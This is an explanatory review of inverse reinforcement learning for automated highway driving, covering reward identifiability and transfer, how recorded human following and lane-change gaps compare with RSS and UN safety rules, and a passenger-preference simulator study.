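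Kim and colleagues tested whether a more realistic assumption about foresight better explains people's choices. One of their two datasets comes from *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2024), in which 47 people each drove a car along a simulated three-lane highway. They earned points at a rate that grew with the square of their speed, and a run ended when they crashed, ran out of fuel or overtook every other car. The original study analysed the driving with adversarial IRL and found that task performance correlated more strongly with self-reported impulsivity than traditional laboratory measures did.

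Every 0.2 seconds the participant could move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The program receives 11 numbers: the car's speed and lane, and for each lane the speed of the vehicle ahead, the gap to it and the gap behind. Kim and colleagues trained one reward together with four driving policies. The policies add up rewards explicitly over 2.4, 3.2, 4.0 and 4.8 seconds respectively, and use a learned estimate of all later rewards. Another network determines how to mix the four policies in each situation. Kim and colleagues trained on 18 traffic scenarios and tested on the remaining four.

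| Model | Participants' actions predicted in new scenarios |
|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth of foresight, 2.4 s | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths, constant within a run | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths, changing with the situation | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 79.4% |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | 79.4% |

About half of the nine-point improvement over standard adversarial IRL appears only when the model lets foresight change from moment to moment. This fits the idea that people look further ahead in some situations than in others, but a model with changing foresight is also more flexible and might fit better for that reason alone. Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy and suggest testing it by putting participants under time pressure. The new model of foresight also made little difference to how closely the programs matched the participants'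 results over a whole run. When the programs drove by themselves, the share of runs in which they overtook everyone differed from the participants' share by about 12 percentage points on average, with or without the new model.

Behaviour cloning predicted the actions better than any method that learned a reward, and a simple rule did just as well. So there was no reason to infer an objective to predict actions on this road. The argument for inferring one depends on the objective transferring to new situations, but all four test scenarios used the same road and the same people.

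Across participants, the reward learned by the new method had an average correlation of 0.857 with the reward from standard adversarial IRL. The new assumption about foresight therefore changed the reward only a little, though it changed the predicted actions a good deal. Training the same method twice on the same data gave similar correlations, from 0.83 to 0.88, so even runs with identical assumptions found somewhat different objectives for the same drivers. The comparison also covers only situations that participants got into, and two rewards that agree on all of these could still differ completely in a situation that everyone avoided.

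At every distance to the car ahead, participants were more averse to speeding up, compared with doing nothing, than either learned reward implied. Some of the caution in people's driving therefore appears only when a policy takes the consequences of an action into account, and not as a penalty on the action in the learned reward. A developer who gave the reward to a planner that looks less far ahead could lose that caution.

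When the vehicle ahead was close, the model relied more on its longer-sighted policies, which slowed down and changed lanes more. This shift was larger for people with higher motor impulsivity scores (a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for task performance). However, retraining the model reproduced the size of the shift only weakly, with a reliability of 0.17 to 0.28, so the shift is a poor measure of an individual driver.

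A program that learns the objective and the planning process together still needs assumptions. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that learning both together always allows absurd solutions if the program is designed to favour simple explanations. For example, a driver who skilfully pursues speed behaves exactly like one who hates speed and always picks the worst action for avoiding it. Kim and colleagues rule this out by fixing the four depths in advance and making all the policies pursue the same reward.

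### Separating the objective from the surroundings

Adversarial IRL, the standard method in that comparison, has a version that Fu and colleagues designed to remove shaping. Its policy network drives in a simulator, and its discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrations and not from the policy:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

Here π is the probability that the policy takes that action in that state, and f is a learned score. Suppose the policy pulls out 20% of the time in some situation and exp(f) is 0.6. The discriminator's probability D that a pull-out is from a human is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π and is about 1.1 here, so the policy learns to pull out more often. Once it does so 60% of the time, D is 50% and the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's pull-outs from a human's.

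At that point f is just the logarithm of the probability that the human takes the action. It records what people did in the training environment and gives no separate account of why, so it will recommend the same actions after the environment has changed. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two learned functions:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The second part has the form of a shaping term and is meant to capture all the effects of the dynamics. The developer then discards h and trains a new policy on g in the new environment.

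They prove that, under strict conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the long-run value of being in a state. The true reward must depend only on the current state, and each action must have a single certain outcome. Every state must also be connected to every other, either directly or through a chain of directly connected pairs. Two states are directly connected if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. Without these connections, the program cannot separate the part of f that belongs to the present state from the part that belongs to the next. The demonstrator must also be noisily rational, and the training must reach its optimum.

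Their experiments show that a successful split can produce a reward that remains useful when conditions change. In a small maze, they moved a wall between training and testing, and only the state-only version of their method reliably found the new way round. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. With the damaged body, the original policy scored −58.8, while a new policy trained on the learned reward scored 130.3 by crawling. The learned reward had kept the purpose of the task, but training directly on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice as much.

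Nearly all of the conditions are hard to meet in traffic. Drivers care about their actions as well as their situation, since they dislike braking hard and changing lanes needlessly. A reward that depends on the state alone can represent these preferences only if the state includes the car's recent acceleration and lane changes.

The larger problem is that other drivers are part of the dynamics. The vehicle behind may yield or speed up, and an observer cannot tell which from its position and speed. The outcome of pulling out is uncertain because it depends on who is driving the other vehicle, and it changes if the automated car becomes pushier and people learn to expect that. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) includes the dynamics in the behavioural model, which makes it easier to ask how far the ambiguity depends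 on them. On a highway, an analyst who misjudges how readily others yield also misjudges the driver's objective.

Training adds another difficulty because the policy has to try actions and see how other vehicles respond. A recording cannot show those responses, so the other vehicles must be simulated. At best, the split removes the simulated drivers' habits from the reward.

It also does not resolve the two-lane example. Speed and lane are both properties of the state, so g could represent a preference for either speed or the left lane. The theorem avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the analyst knows how the driver behaves in every state, including one with a slow left lane beside a fast right one, but the recording contains no such state.

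### A lane-change application

In *Human-like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a Berkeley-led team (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to highway lane changes. Their simulator has a 500-metre road with three lanes in each direction and gaps of one to three seconds between vehicles. The car starts in the middle lane and soon receives an instruction to move left or right. Ten times a second, it chooses one of five actions: aim for the gap ahead, the gap alongside or the gap behind, move into the gap alongside, or stay behind the vehicle in its own lane. A vehicle in the target lane yields only if the car's sideways position and speed meet certain conditions. Otherwise, the car may have to return to its original lane.

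A set of rules, rather than people, generated the 5,000 demonstrations, using complete information about how the simulated vehicles would move. The rules check that a lane change is safe and comfortable, then pick the gap the car can reach fastest. "Human-like" in the title therefore describes the aim of the research.

The researchers also gave the discriminator four signals of their own: +15 for completing the lane change, −30 for a crash, −1 for entering another vehicle's safety margin and +0.3 for moving sideways. The program learns how much weight to give each one. The total reward in the table comes from a separate formula for safety, efficiency and comfort, which the researchers used for evaluation.

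| Method | Completed lane changes | Decision steps (0.1 s each) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation, no reward learned | 95.5% | 77 | 15.7 |
| Adversarial IRL | 99% | 68 | 17.6 |
| Adversarial IRL with the four signals | 100% | 66 | 22.1 |
| Rule-based demonstrator | 100% | 68 | 24.2 |

These results are from training. The separate tests ran each saved version of a program 50 times, and even if every run succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

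The Berkeley team left out the split into g and h. Their discriminator uses a single score, f, for each state and action, and a score of this kind ends up recording the demonstrator's habits. The training figures suggest that this happened. Without the four signals, the discriminator finished with an average loss of 0.694, almost the same as the 0.693 per example it would get by assigning 50% to everything. So f was probably just reproducing the demonstrator's action probabilities. Pin Wang and colleagues describe the learned reward as potentially useful for adapting to different environments, but they did not test it in one. They wrote the demonstrator's rules themselves, so they could also have checked whether the learned reward matched those rules, which is impossible with recordings of real drivers.

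### Learning from more than one environment

Watching people with the same objective in different surroundings can help resolve this ambiguity. For example, data from an hour when both lanes run at the same speed would distinguish the first and last columns of the two-lane table, because 50% of drivers would choose left under one and 80% under the other. Thirty independent choices would usually be enough to tell which is right.

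Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this remedy is reliable. Earlier theory had a yes-or-no test for whether the dynamics of two environments differ in the right way. If they do, and the analyst knows exactly how an expert behaves in both, the reward is determined up to a constant and transfers to any environment. With a finite number of demonstrations, passing the test does not guarantee that the recovered reward will transfer.

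Their counterexample has two states and an expert who wants to be in state 1. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75%, whatever the expert does. In the other, the probability is 25%, except that one action in one state raises it very slightly. This tiny effect is enough to pass the test. But because the expert can hardly influence the next state, the demonstrations provide little evidence about the reward, and the reward with its sign reversed fits both sets almost as well. In a third environment where actions do matter, a policy trained on the reversed reward heads for state 0. Similarly, two recordings of dense queues in which nobody could change lanes might differ in many details and still provide very little evidence of what the drivers wanted.

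Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle θ that measures how differently the two environments respond to actions. Their bound on the loss after transfer is proportional to 1 / sin²(θ/2), so halving a small θ makes the bound about four times as large. They confirmed the pattern in a grid world where wind pushed one expert north and the other east. Stronger wind made the two environments more different, and the learned reward transferred better to a grid with wind from a new direction.

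Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to environments that are similar enough. Skalse and Abate, by contrast, found that even a tiny change can be disastrous. The results differ mainly because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how large the reward can be, which excludes the enormous shaping terms behind the negative result. The transfer result is probably the relevant one for engineers, because practical methods limit the weights too. However, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants in their bounds are so large that the learned reward would have to fit the experts almost perfectly for the guarantee to be useful.

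Both theorems about several experts assume that the experts share one reward. Commuters in Los Angeles and drivers on the motorway near Cologne may well want different things. If so, combining their recordings to narrow down the reward would wrongly treat two different rewards as one. Following the same people on several roads would be better, but the overhead recordings show each car only briefly and can't be used to identify it on another day.

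### Choosing when several objectives remain

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, assume that no more data will arrive and the car must still act. They call the set of all rewards that explain the demonstrations the feasible set, and sort existing methods by how they use it. Most methods take whichever reward the program finds, which works if that reward is the right one. Cautious methods choose the policy whose worst loss under any reward in the set is smallest. Averaging methods choose the policy with the smallest average loss across the set.

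Averaging is simple because the value of a policy is proportional to the reward. Minimising the average loss over many rewards therefore gives the same policy as planning once with the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid. They derive a formula for it and show that the usual average, which counts every reward between −1 and 1 equally, favours policies that more of those rewards support. Their version corrects for this. It also allows the new environment to limit some cost, which could be a safety requirement.

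In the two-lane example, the middle column of the table is an even average over all mixtures from pure speed to pure lane preference. At 20 and 25 m/s, the two lanes then score exactly the same, which fairly summarizes the recording's evidence about that traffic.

Averaging is riskier when an action would be disastrous under one of the objectives. For example, ten objectives might fit the driving equally well. Under nine of them, pulling out scores 1 point better than staying, and under the tenth it scores 8 points worse. The average loss is 0.8 points for pulling out and 0.9 for staying, so an averaging method pulls out. The cautious method stays, because staying can lose at most 1 point, while pulling out could lose 8. Averaging seems sensible for choosing between lanes moving at similar speeds. The cautious method is easier to defend when a gap is dangerous under one plausible objective,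 but a car that used it for every decision might never merge.

### What an engineer can do

The easiest precaution is to check which features are correlated in the recordings before fitting an objective. On German motorways, drivers must normally keep right and overtake on the left, so the left lane is nearly always faster and the highD recordings will contain few exceptions. An engineer can look for these exceptions, such as a queue in the left lane behind a slow overtaking truck, and make sure that they are in the training data. If there are none, the engineer should not present the weights on speed and lane as separate findings.

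The engineer can then report all the sets of weights that fit nearly as well as the best, instead of just one. For a weighted sum of features, the engineer varies the weights and keeps every combination that gives the recorded driving a probability close to the maximum. For a neural network, the engineer trains it several times with different random starts, planning horizons and feature scales. Repeated runs in the foresight study had correlations of 0.83 to 0.88, which suggests that changing the random start alone would produce visible differences.

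Most of those differences will not affect any decision, so the next step is to find the ones that do. Researchers can use a simulator to search for scenes in which the objectives that still fit the data favour different manoeuvres, as they do at 20 and 25 m/s. They can often learn what drivers do in such scenes by looking for similar moments in other recordings or by putting people in a driving simulator. A few dozen of these observations can do more to distinguish the objectives than another thousand hours of ordinary traffic.

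This search will miss an error if all of the objectives lack the same feature, such as an approaching exit, because they will agree with one another. The engineer therefore also has to compare their choices with what people did on roads outside the training data. Where the objectives disagree about a near-crash, neither ordinary recordings nor volunteers on a public road can supply the answer, so the designers have to decide for themselves how the car should behave.

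## How human highway driving compares with formal safety rules

Designers deciding how a car should behave near a crash can draw on regulations, traffic law and published safety models, which already define how much room a car must leave. A large minority of recorded lane changes leave less room than these definitions require, and on some stretches of motorway most drivers in the fast lane follow more closely than the definitions allow.

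### What regulators require

The most specific rules for highways are in UN Regulation 157. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while a driver stays ready to take over, and since a 2022 amendment it also covers systems that change lanes. Up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets a minimum time headway that rises with speed and reaches 1.6 seconds, or 27 metres, at 60 km/h. Above that speed, the car must keep the distance required by national traffic law. A lane change must not force a vehicle approaching in the target lane to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap between the two vehicles must never be shorter than the distance the car changing lanes travels in one second, which is 28 metres at 100 km/h. The responsible UN forum might amend the regulation in June 2026, according to a paper by the Council of the European Union.

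National traffic law is often vaguer. The German code requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop safely if the vehicle ahead suddenly slows or stops, but it gives no number. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translated the German rules for dual carriageways into logical formulas that a program can check, and found gaps and contradictions in the rules. For example, the code gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way but also requires drivers to merge in turn where a lane ends, without specifying which rule prevails.

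Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard. It requires the government to draw up safety principles that aim either to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" or to make the roads safer with them than without them. Careful and competent drivers are a stricter benchmark than the average driver in a recording. British law on careless driving already uses almost the same phrase, and the Highway Code advises a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, so it would be hard to argue that someone who habitually follows at one second is careful.

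On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the newest requirements, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks these texts, the new Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some lighter vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, a documented argument that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a parallel Global Technical Regulation calls for virtual, test-track and real-world testing, and for monitoring once the vehicles are on the road. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed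 the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but regards them as the start of an evolving framework and does not think they validate the technology.

A manufacturer that based a car's decisions on recorded human driving would have to defend those decisions in its safety case. Saying that people drive the same way would be a weak defence if people regularly leave too little room, and checking whether they do requires defining how much room is enough.

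### A safe distance computed from the worst case

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a formal definition of safe driving, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) by three researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. It is meant to turn the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, into formulas. A car in the middle of a busy highway cannot rule out every crash, since another car can always swerve into it. RSS is therefore meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. Two of its five basic rules matter most on highways: do not hit anyone from behind, and do not cut in recklessly.

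The safe distance assumes a bad but plausible sequence of events. The vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until its driver or computer reacts, and then brakes with at least a certain force until it stops. The distance is safe if the two do not touch:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

Here the rear car travels at speed v₁, has reaction time ρ, accelerates at a during that time and then brakes at b₁. The leader travels at v₂ and brakes at b₂. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the leader's braking distance. If the result is negative, the formula sets it to zero.

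Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s). The following car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its reaction time and then brakes at 8 m/s², while the leader brakes at 10 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, the following car covers 13.5 metres before it brakes and 72.8 metres while braking. The leader stops within 55.6 metres, so the safe distance is about 31 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it is about 57 metres. Small changes in the other assumptions affect the safe distance just as much.

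| Reaction time | Own braking | Leader's braking | Safe distance at 120 km/h | Time headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 31 m | 0.9 s |
| 1.0 s | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 57 m | 1.7 s |
| 0.4 s | 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 55 m | 1.7 s |
| 0.4 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 17 m | 0.5 s |

Nearly half of the 31 metres therefore comes from the assumption that the vehicle ahead has better brakes. At 60 km/h, the RSS formula gives 12 metres for a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and 26 metres for one second, so the 27 metres in Regulation 157 is roughly what RSS would require of a car that reacted as slowly as a person.

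RSS also prescribes how a car must respond when it no longer has a safe distance. After the reaction time, it must brake with at least the assumed force until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this will never hit the vehicle ahead, if that vehicle neither reverses nor brakes harder than assumed. The guarantee does not cover pile-ups, because a vehicle that runs into a stationary truck stops far more abruptly than any brakes could stop it.

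Someone has to choose the parameter values, which means trading caution against traffic flow. In the example, a car would need a gap of 86 metres if the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. They want regulators to set the values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an RSS software library, describes its values as "only suggestions and open for discussion". *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) takes its braking value from a German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. Its parameters give 61 metres at 120 km/h, about twice the distance in the first row of the table. A claim that some share of drivers is "RSS-safe" therefore means little without the parameters.

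### Distances on the motorway

Wang and colleagues checked the 12,380 lane changes in the highD recordings and 4,604 merges in exiD against RSS. A lane change passed if the car kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead in its old lane and from the vehicles ahead and behind in its new lane. The check assumed that the driver behind would brake only gently, at 1.2 m/s² after 0.7 seconds. The last two columns of the table apply a relaxed version of the rule, which assumes that the vehicle ahead rarely brakes as hard as it can.

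| Own / leader's braking | Safe lane changes | Safe merges | Lane changes, relaxed | Merges, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 8 m/s² | 88.6% | 94.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% |
| 8 / 10 m/s² | 76.1% | 90.9% | 92.1% | 97.5% |
| 8 / 12 m/s² | 67.7% | 86.0% | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| 6 / 12 m/s² | 51.1% | 66.2% | 72.8% | 81.1% |

The second row uses the braking values that Wang and colleagues took from earlier work. With those values, about 2,960 lane changes and 420 merges broke the rule. Even if all vehicles could brake equally hard, one lane change in nine would have failed. The test was lenient in giving the car changing lanes a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, a value meant for automated vehicles. People react more slowly, so fewer would have passed with their own reaction times.

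Esterle and colleagues used a one-second reaction time and a different formula to assess driving at two merging sites, one in Germany and one on a Chinese highway. At both sites, about one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead for about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. About 1% of drivers in Germany and just over 2% in China broke the rule about merging in turn. The agreement with the Karlsruhe figure of 76.1% is partly a coincidence, since the roads, speeds and parameters all differ, but both counts suggest that cutting in too close is common and not limited to a few reckless drivers.

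UDV, the German insurers' accident research institute, used drones to film traffic on 20 stretches of open motorway, half of them at accident black spots. *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (UDV, 2024) treats any following gap under two seconds as critical, because a distance in metres equal to half the speed in km/h corresponds to 1.8 seconds. In the left lane of three-lane motorways, 43% of gaps at the black spots and 52% at the comparison sites were critical. In the right lane, 26% were critical at both. On two-lane motorways, more than 60% of gaps in the left lane were under two seconds, and 28% were under one.

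At 120 km/h, the minimum gap under RSS is about one second for an automated car that reacts in 0.4 seconds. More than a quarter of the drivers in those left lanes therefore kept a gap that would be barely acceptable, or too short, even for a car that reacts much faster than they do.

Lane changes also put pressure on the driver behind. When drivers moved from the right lane to the middle one, 30% of them used a gap of less than 100 metres between the vehicles in front and behind. In at least 80% of those cases the vehicle behind was travelling faster, and in about a quarter it was at least 20 km/h faster. At the start of a move to the left, 28% of all vehicles were within 25 metres of the vehicle ahead, as were 40% of trucks following another truck. That distance is too short if the vehicle ahead brakes before the driver has changed lanes, although following closely is understandable because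 the driver expects to leave the lane within seconds.

### Speeding, and evidence from cities

None of these motorway studies measured speeding. Long stretches of German motorway have no speed limit, and the rush-hour traffic on US-101 was too slow for drivers to exceed the limit. Wang and colleagues mention drivers of fast cars who aim for a speed just below where penalties begin, which in some countries is 10% over the limit. The best measurements of speeding come from cities and suburbs, where limits are lower, queues are more common and enforcement is different, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for highways.

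Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, analysed recordings by Waymo's automated cars in urban and suburban areas of six American cities. They scored each driver by dividing the speed limit by the driver's speed, up to a maximum of 1, and excluded vehicles travelling below 80% of the limit. Just over 60% of the scores showed strict compliance. Almost all the others were above 0.75, which the researchers describe as no more than 25% over the limit. By their formula, a score of 0.75 means 33% over the limit, or about 67 km/h where the limit is 50 km/h.

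For following distance, Bogdoll and colleagues used a stricter rule of three seconds, and over half of drivers met it. But drivers with nobody ahead automatically received the top score, so the share among those following someone must be lower. They note that severe violations of either rule were rare. They argue that an automated car should account for how far people usually bend a rule, and that a car that doesn't can disturb the traffic around it.

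*Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024), a Mercedes-Benz-led study, examined four other datasets of mostly city driving. It flagged road users who exceeded 14 m/s (50 km/h), a common urban limit. The share flagged in the training recordings ranged from 1.3% to 6.3%, but the program had no data on each road's limit, so some of these road users were traveling at a legal speed. Times to collision of under two seconds were very rare, at 0.42% or less.

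The figures for harsh acceleration and braking from Kurenkov and colleagues mainly show problems in the data. In the Argoverse 2 collection, recorded by sensors on cars, 11.7% of road users appeared to speed up or slow down at more than 6 m/s², which few drivers do. In the drone recordings the share was 0.00%. One of the four collections contained speeds of almost 100 m/s. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend filtering out both the noise and the undesirable driving. The two are hard to separate, since a tracking error that places a car too far forward produces a short gap, just as tailgating does.

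### Does the absence of crashes show that the rule is too strict?

Nobody crashed in the highD and exiD recordings, although nearly a quarter of the lane changes were unsafe under RSS. Wang and colleagues take this as an indication that the rule does not match what people accept. They are right in the narrow sense that the recordings show which gaps drivers accept, but the data are far too small to show that those gaps were safe or that the rule exaggerates the danger.

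If each lane change has a probability p of ending in a crash, the chance of seeing none in n lane changes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). Zero crashes in 12,380 lane changes therefore excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 4,100. The highD vehicles covered at most 46,000 kilometres, or about 3.7 kilometres per lane change. A rate of one in 4,100 would therefore mean a crash roughly every 15,000 kilometres, a distance many people drive in a year. Actual crash rates are at least twenty times lower, but the dataset is too small to distinguish the two.

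The bound is even weaker for the 2,960 lane changes that broke the rule, which are the only ones that can show whether breaking it is dangerous. The absence of crashes among them rules out only crash rates above about one per 990 such lane changes.

When the distance is too short, RSS predicts a crash only if the vehicle ahead brakes at its limit during that time, which almost never happens. Wang and colleagues found that only six of the 107,613 vehicles in highD braked harder than 5 m/s². If each vehicle was in view for about 14 seconds, that is one case of hard braking in roughly 70 hours of driving. The 2,960 unsafe lane changes, at five seconds each, add up to about four hours. If unsafe lane changes and hard braking ahead occur independently, the chance that they coincided even once was only about 6%. We would therefore expect a recording without crashes whether the rule is exactly right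 or much too strict.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a similar argument about automated cars before anyone applied it to their own rule. They put the human rate of fatal accidents at about one in a million hours of driving and suggest that society will expect machines to be a thousand times better. Demonstrating this by driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software. Millions of miles without a death are therefore weak evidence of how safe a machine is, and a few tens of thousands of kilometres are even weaker evidence of how safe human drivers are.

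Accident statistics are more informative but not conclusive. In 2022, the German authorities recorded 23,190 driving errors in motorway accidents with injuries, and 30% of them were insufficient distance, up from 20% in 2010. Insufficient distance has replaced inappropriate speed as the most common cause. The category is partly circular, because a rear-end collision itself gives the officer a reason to record that the rear car was too close. UDV found more short gaps in the left lane at its three-lane comparison sites than at the black spots, so the frequency of short gaps does not by itself explain where people crash. Queues seem to be an important part of the explanation. In a sample of 300 accident descriptions, 32% mentioned a traffic jam and another 25% mentioned braking because of the traffic.

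### The case for a looser rule

A better argument against the strict rule is that drivers watch more than the vehicle ahead. The driver of that vehicle has little reason to brake as hard as possible when the road in front is clear, and an attentive driver behind can see the brake lights of a queue further up. UDV's figures fit this idea. In light traffic on three-lane motorways, cars following another car were within two seconds of it in about 30% of cases, compared with about 20% for cars following a truck, which blocks the view. Trucks are also slower and mostly keep to the right, so the blocked view may not be the only reason for the difference.

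Wang and colleagues built this argument into their relaxed rule. They assume that the second vehicle ahead brakes at 10 m/s², calculate how hard the first would have to brake to avoid hitting it, and use that value or 5 m/s², whichever is greater. This raises the share of lane changes counted as safe from 76.1% to 92.1%, and that of merges from 90.9% to 97.5%. In support, they point out that all six cases of hard braking in highD were reactions to a vehicle in front, but six is a small sample. Even if a third of all hard braking had other causes, such as debris or an animal on the road, a sample of six would contain only reactions to a vehicle in front about one time in eleven.

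The relaxed rule can also allow very short gaps. In the example at 120 km/h, if the vehicle ahead brakes at 5 m/s² and the car behind at 8 m/s², the car behind loses 0.6 metres of its gap while it reacts and another 1.3 metres before its stronger braking has evened out the speeds, so a gap of two metres would be enough. Wang and colleagues allow this only during the lane change, after which every vehicle has to restore its usual distance, and only if no other vehicle can move in between the two ahead. They consider this last condition almost impossible to check for free lane changes on a road with several lanes and recommend the original rule there. The 92.1% therefore measures compliance with a rule that its designers would not generally use for those manoeuvres.

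Overcautious driving can also cause problems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful car should change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because such a car would block traffic and confuse other drivers. Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024), in *eRSS-RAMP*, also warn that worst-case distances can make driving too conservative. If every car in a lane kept a 57-metre gap at 120 km/h, the lane could carry about 1,900 cars an hour, compared with 3,300 if the gap were 31 metres. Other drivers are also more likely to move into a long gap, and each time the automated car has to slow down to restore its distance, which can surprise the driver behind.

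These drawbacks are a reason to choose the parameters carefully, but they do not make the recorded gaps safe. None of the motorway counts measures how many crashes overcautious cars would cause, and a two-second gap is hardly extreme, since most drivers in the right lane keep one.

### What a learned objective takes over from the drivers

A program that fits an objective to these recordings treats all of them as examples of what drivers want. If it learns from the left lane of a two-lane German motorway, where most gaps are under two seconds, the fitted objective will allow such gaps.

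How dangerous this is depends partly on the car. An automated car that reacts in 0.4 seconds needs a gap of only 31 metres at 120 km/h, so a one-second headway, which is reckless for a person, can just satisfy RSS on a dry road. If the car can brake at only 6 m/s², that headway is too short. When an automated car pulls in front of a human driver, the safe gap depends on the human's slower reactions. Copying the gaps that people leave behind them in lane changes is therefore more dangerous than copying their following distances.

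The first version of Huang and colleagues' objective penalises any deviation from a desired speed. If the analyst estimates that speed from drivers who do 130 where the limit is 120, the objective penalises the car for obeying the limit. An easy correction is to set the automated car's desired speed within the legal range, as Wang and colleagues do.

The way the objective weighs safety against time is harder to correct. Its front-risk feature, exp(−h²), rises smoothly from 0.37 to 0.53 as the headway h shrinks from 1 second to 0.8, with no threshold at 0.92 seconds, where the RSS distance for 120 km/h lies. Suppose, with invented weights, that one unit of front risk counts as much as 10 m/s of speed. Then a gain of 1.6 m/s is enough to compensate for shortening the headway from 1 second to 0.8, which violates the RSS distance. With a higher weight on risk, the driver would need a larger speed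 gain, but a large enough gain could still compensate for the violation.

The weights that Wang and colleagues learned from free lane changes imply a trade-off between risk and speed. The weights are −0.367 for risk and 0.183 for speed, so if everything else is equal, a manoeuvre that brings the car closer to its desired speed by 10% of that speed can raise the probability of emergency braking by five percentage points and still score the same. People make this kind of trade-off whenever they pull out into a tight gap to avoid being stuck behind a truck. RSS does not allow it, because a distance of 25 metres is too short at 120 km/h however much time the driver would save.

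## Whether people want an automated car to drive as they do

A driver who is comfortable following one second behind a truck may not want to ride in an automated car that does the same, because a passenger doesn't know in advance when the car will brake or pull out. An objective inferred from demonstrations describes how people drive, but an automated car would use it when those people are passengers, and its decisions would also affect everyone else on the road.

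### Fifteen students in a simulator

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this question with 15 students, most of them aged 18 to 24. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile track in a simulator with a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through parts of the same route in four driving styles: their own, a different student's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded themselves.

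The students did not know that any of the driving was their own. To keep them from recognising it, the researchers changed the scenery, the other cars and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out wobbles in the steering. Two of the four test tasks took place on an expressway. In the first, the vehicle ahead slowed and forced a lane change, and in the second, another car was also approaching fast in the target lane. The other two were turns at city junctions. After each ride, the students rated its comfort and safety, how much they would like it for everyday use, and how closely it resembled their own driving.

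The researchers scored how defensive each ride was by averaging features such as headway and turning speed. Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). That figure probably overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats about 60 choices as independent although they came from 15 people. The preference was clear for the lane change with a fast car approaching and for the left turn, but in the first expressway task the students chose, on average, a slightly more aggressive style than their own.

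Nine of the 15 students preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. The other six seem to have given their own style the top rating, alone or tied, on all four tasks. Someone picking one of four styles at random would have a 1 in 256 chance of choosing their own every time. Ties raise that chance, but six out of 15 is still far above it, so some students seem to have liked their own driving.

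On each task, 80 to 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67% were wrong about which style that was. One student complained that a car left more room than the student would have, although the driving was the student's own. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. Participants may also have assumed that the style they enjoyed was their own, since they answered both questions in the same interview.

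The researchers acknowledge other limits of the experiment. The students could only choose the best of four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted. The simulator also didn't move, so they could see hard braking but not feel it.

### Later studies

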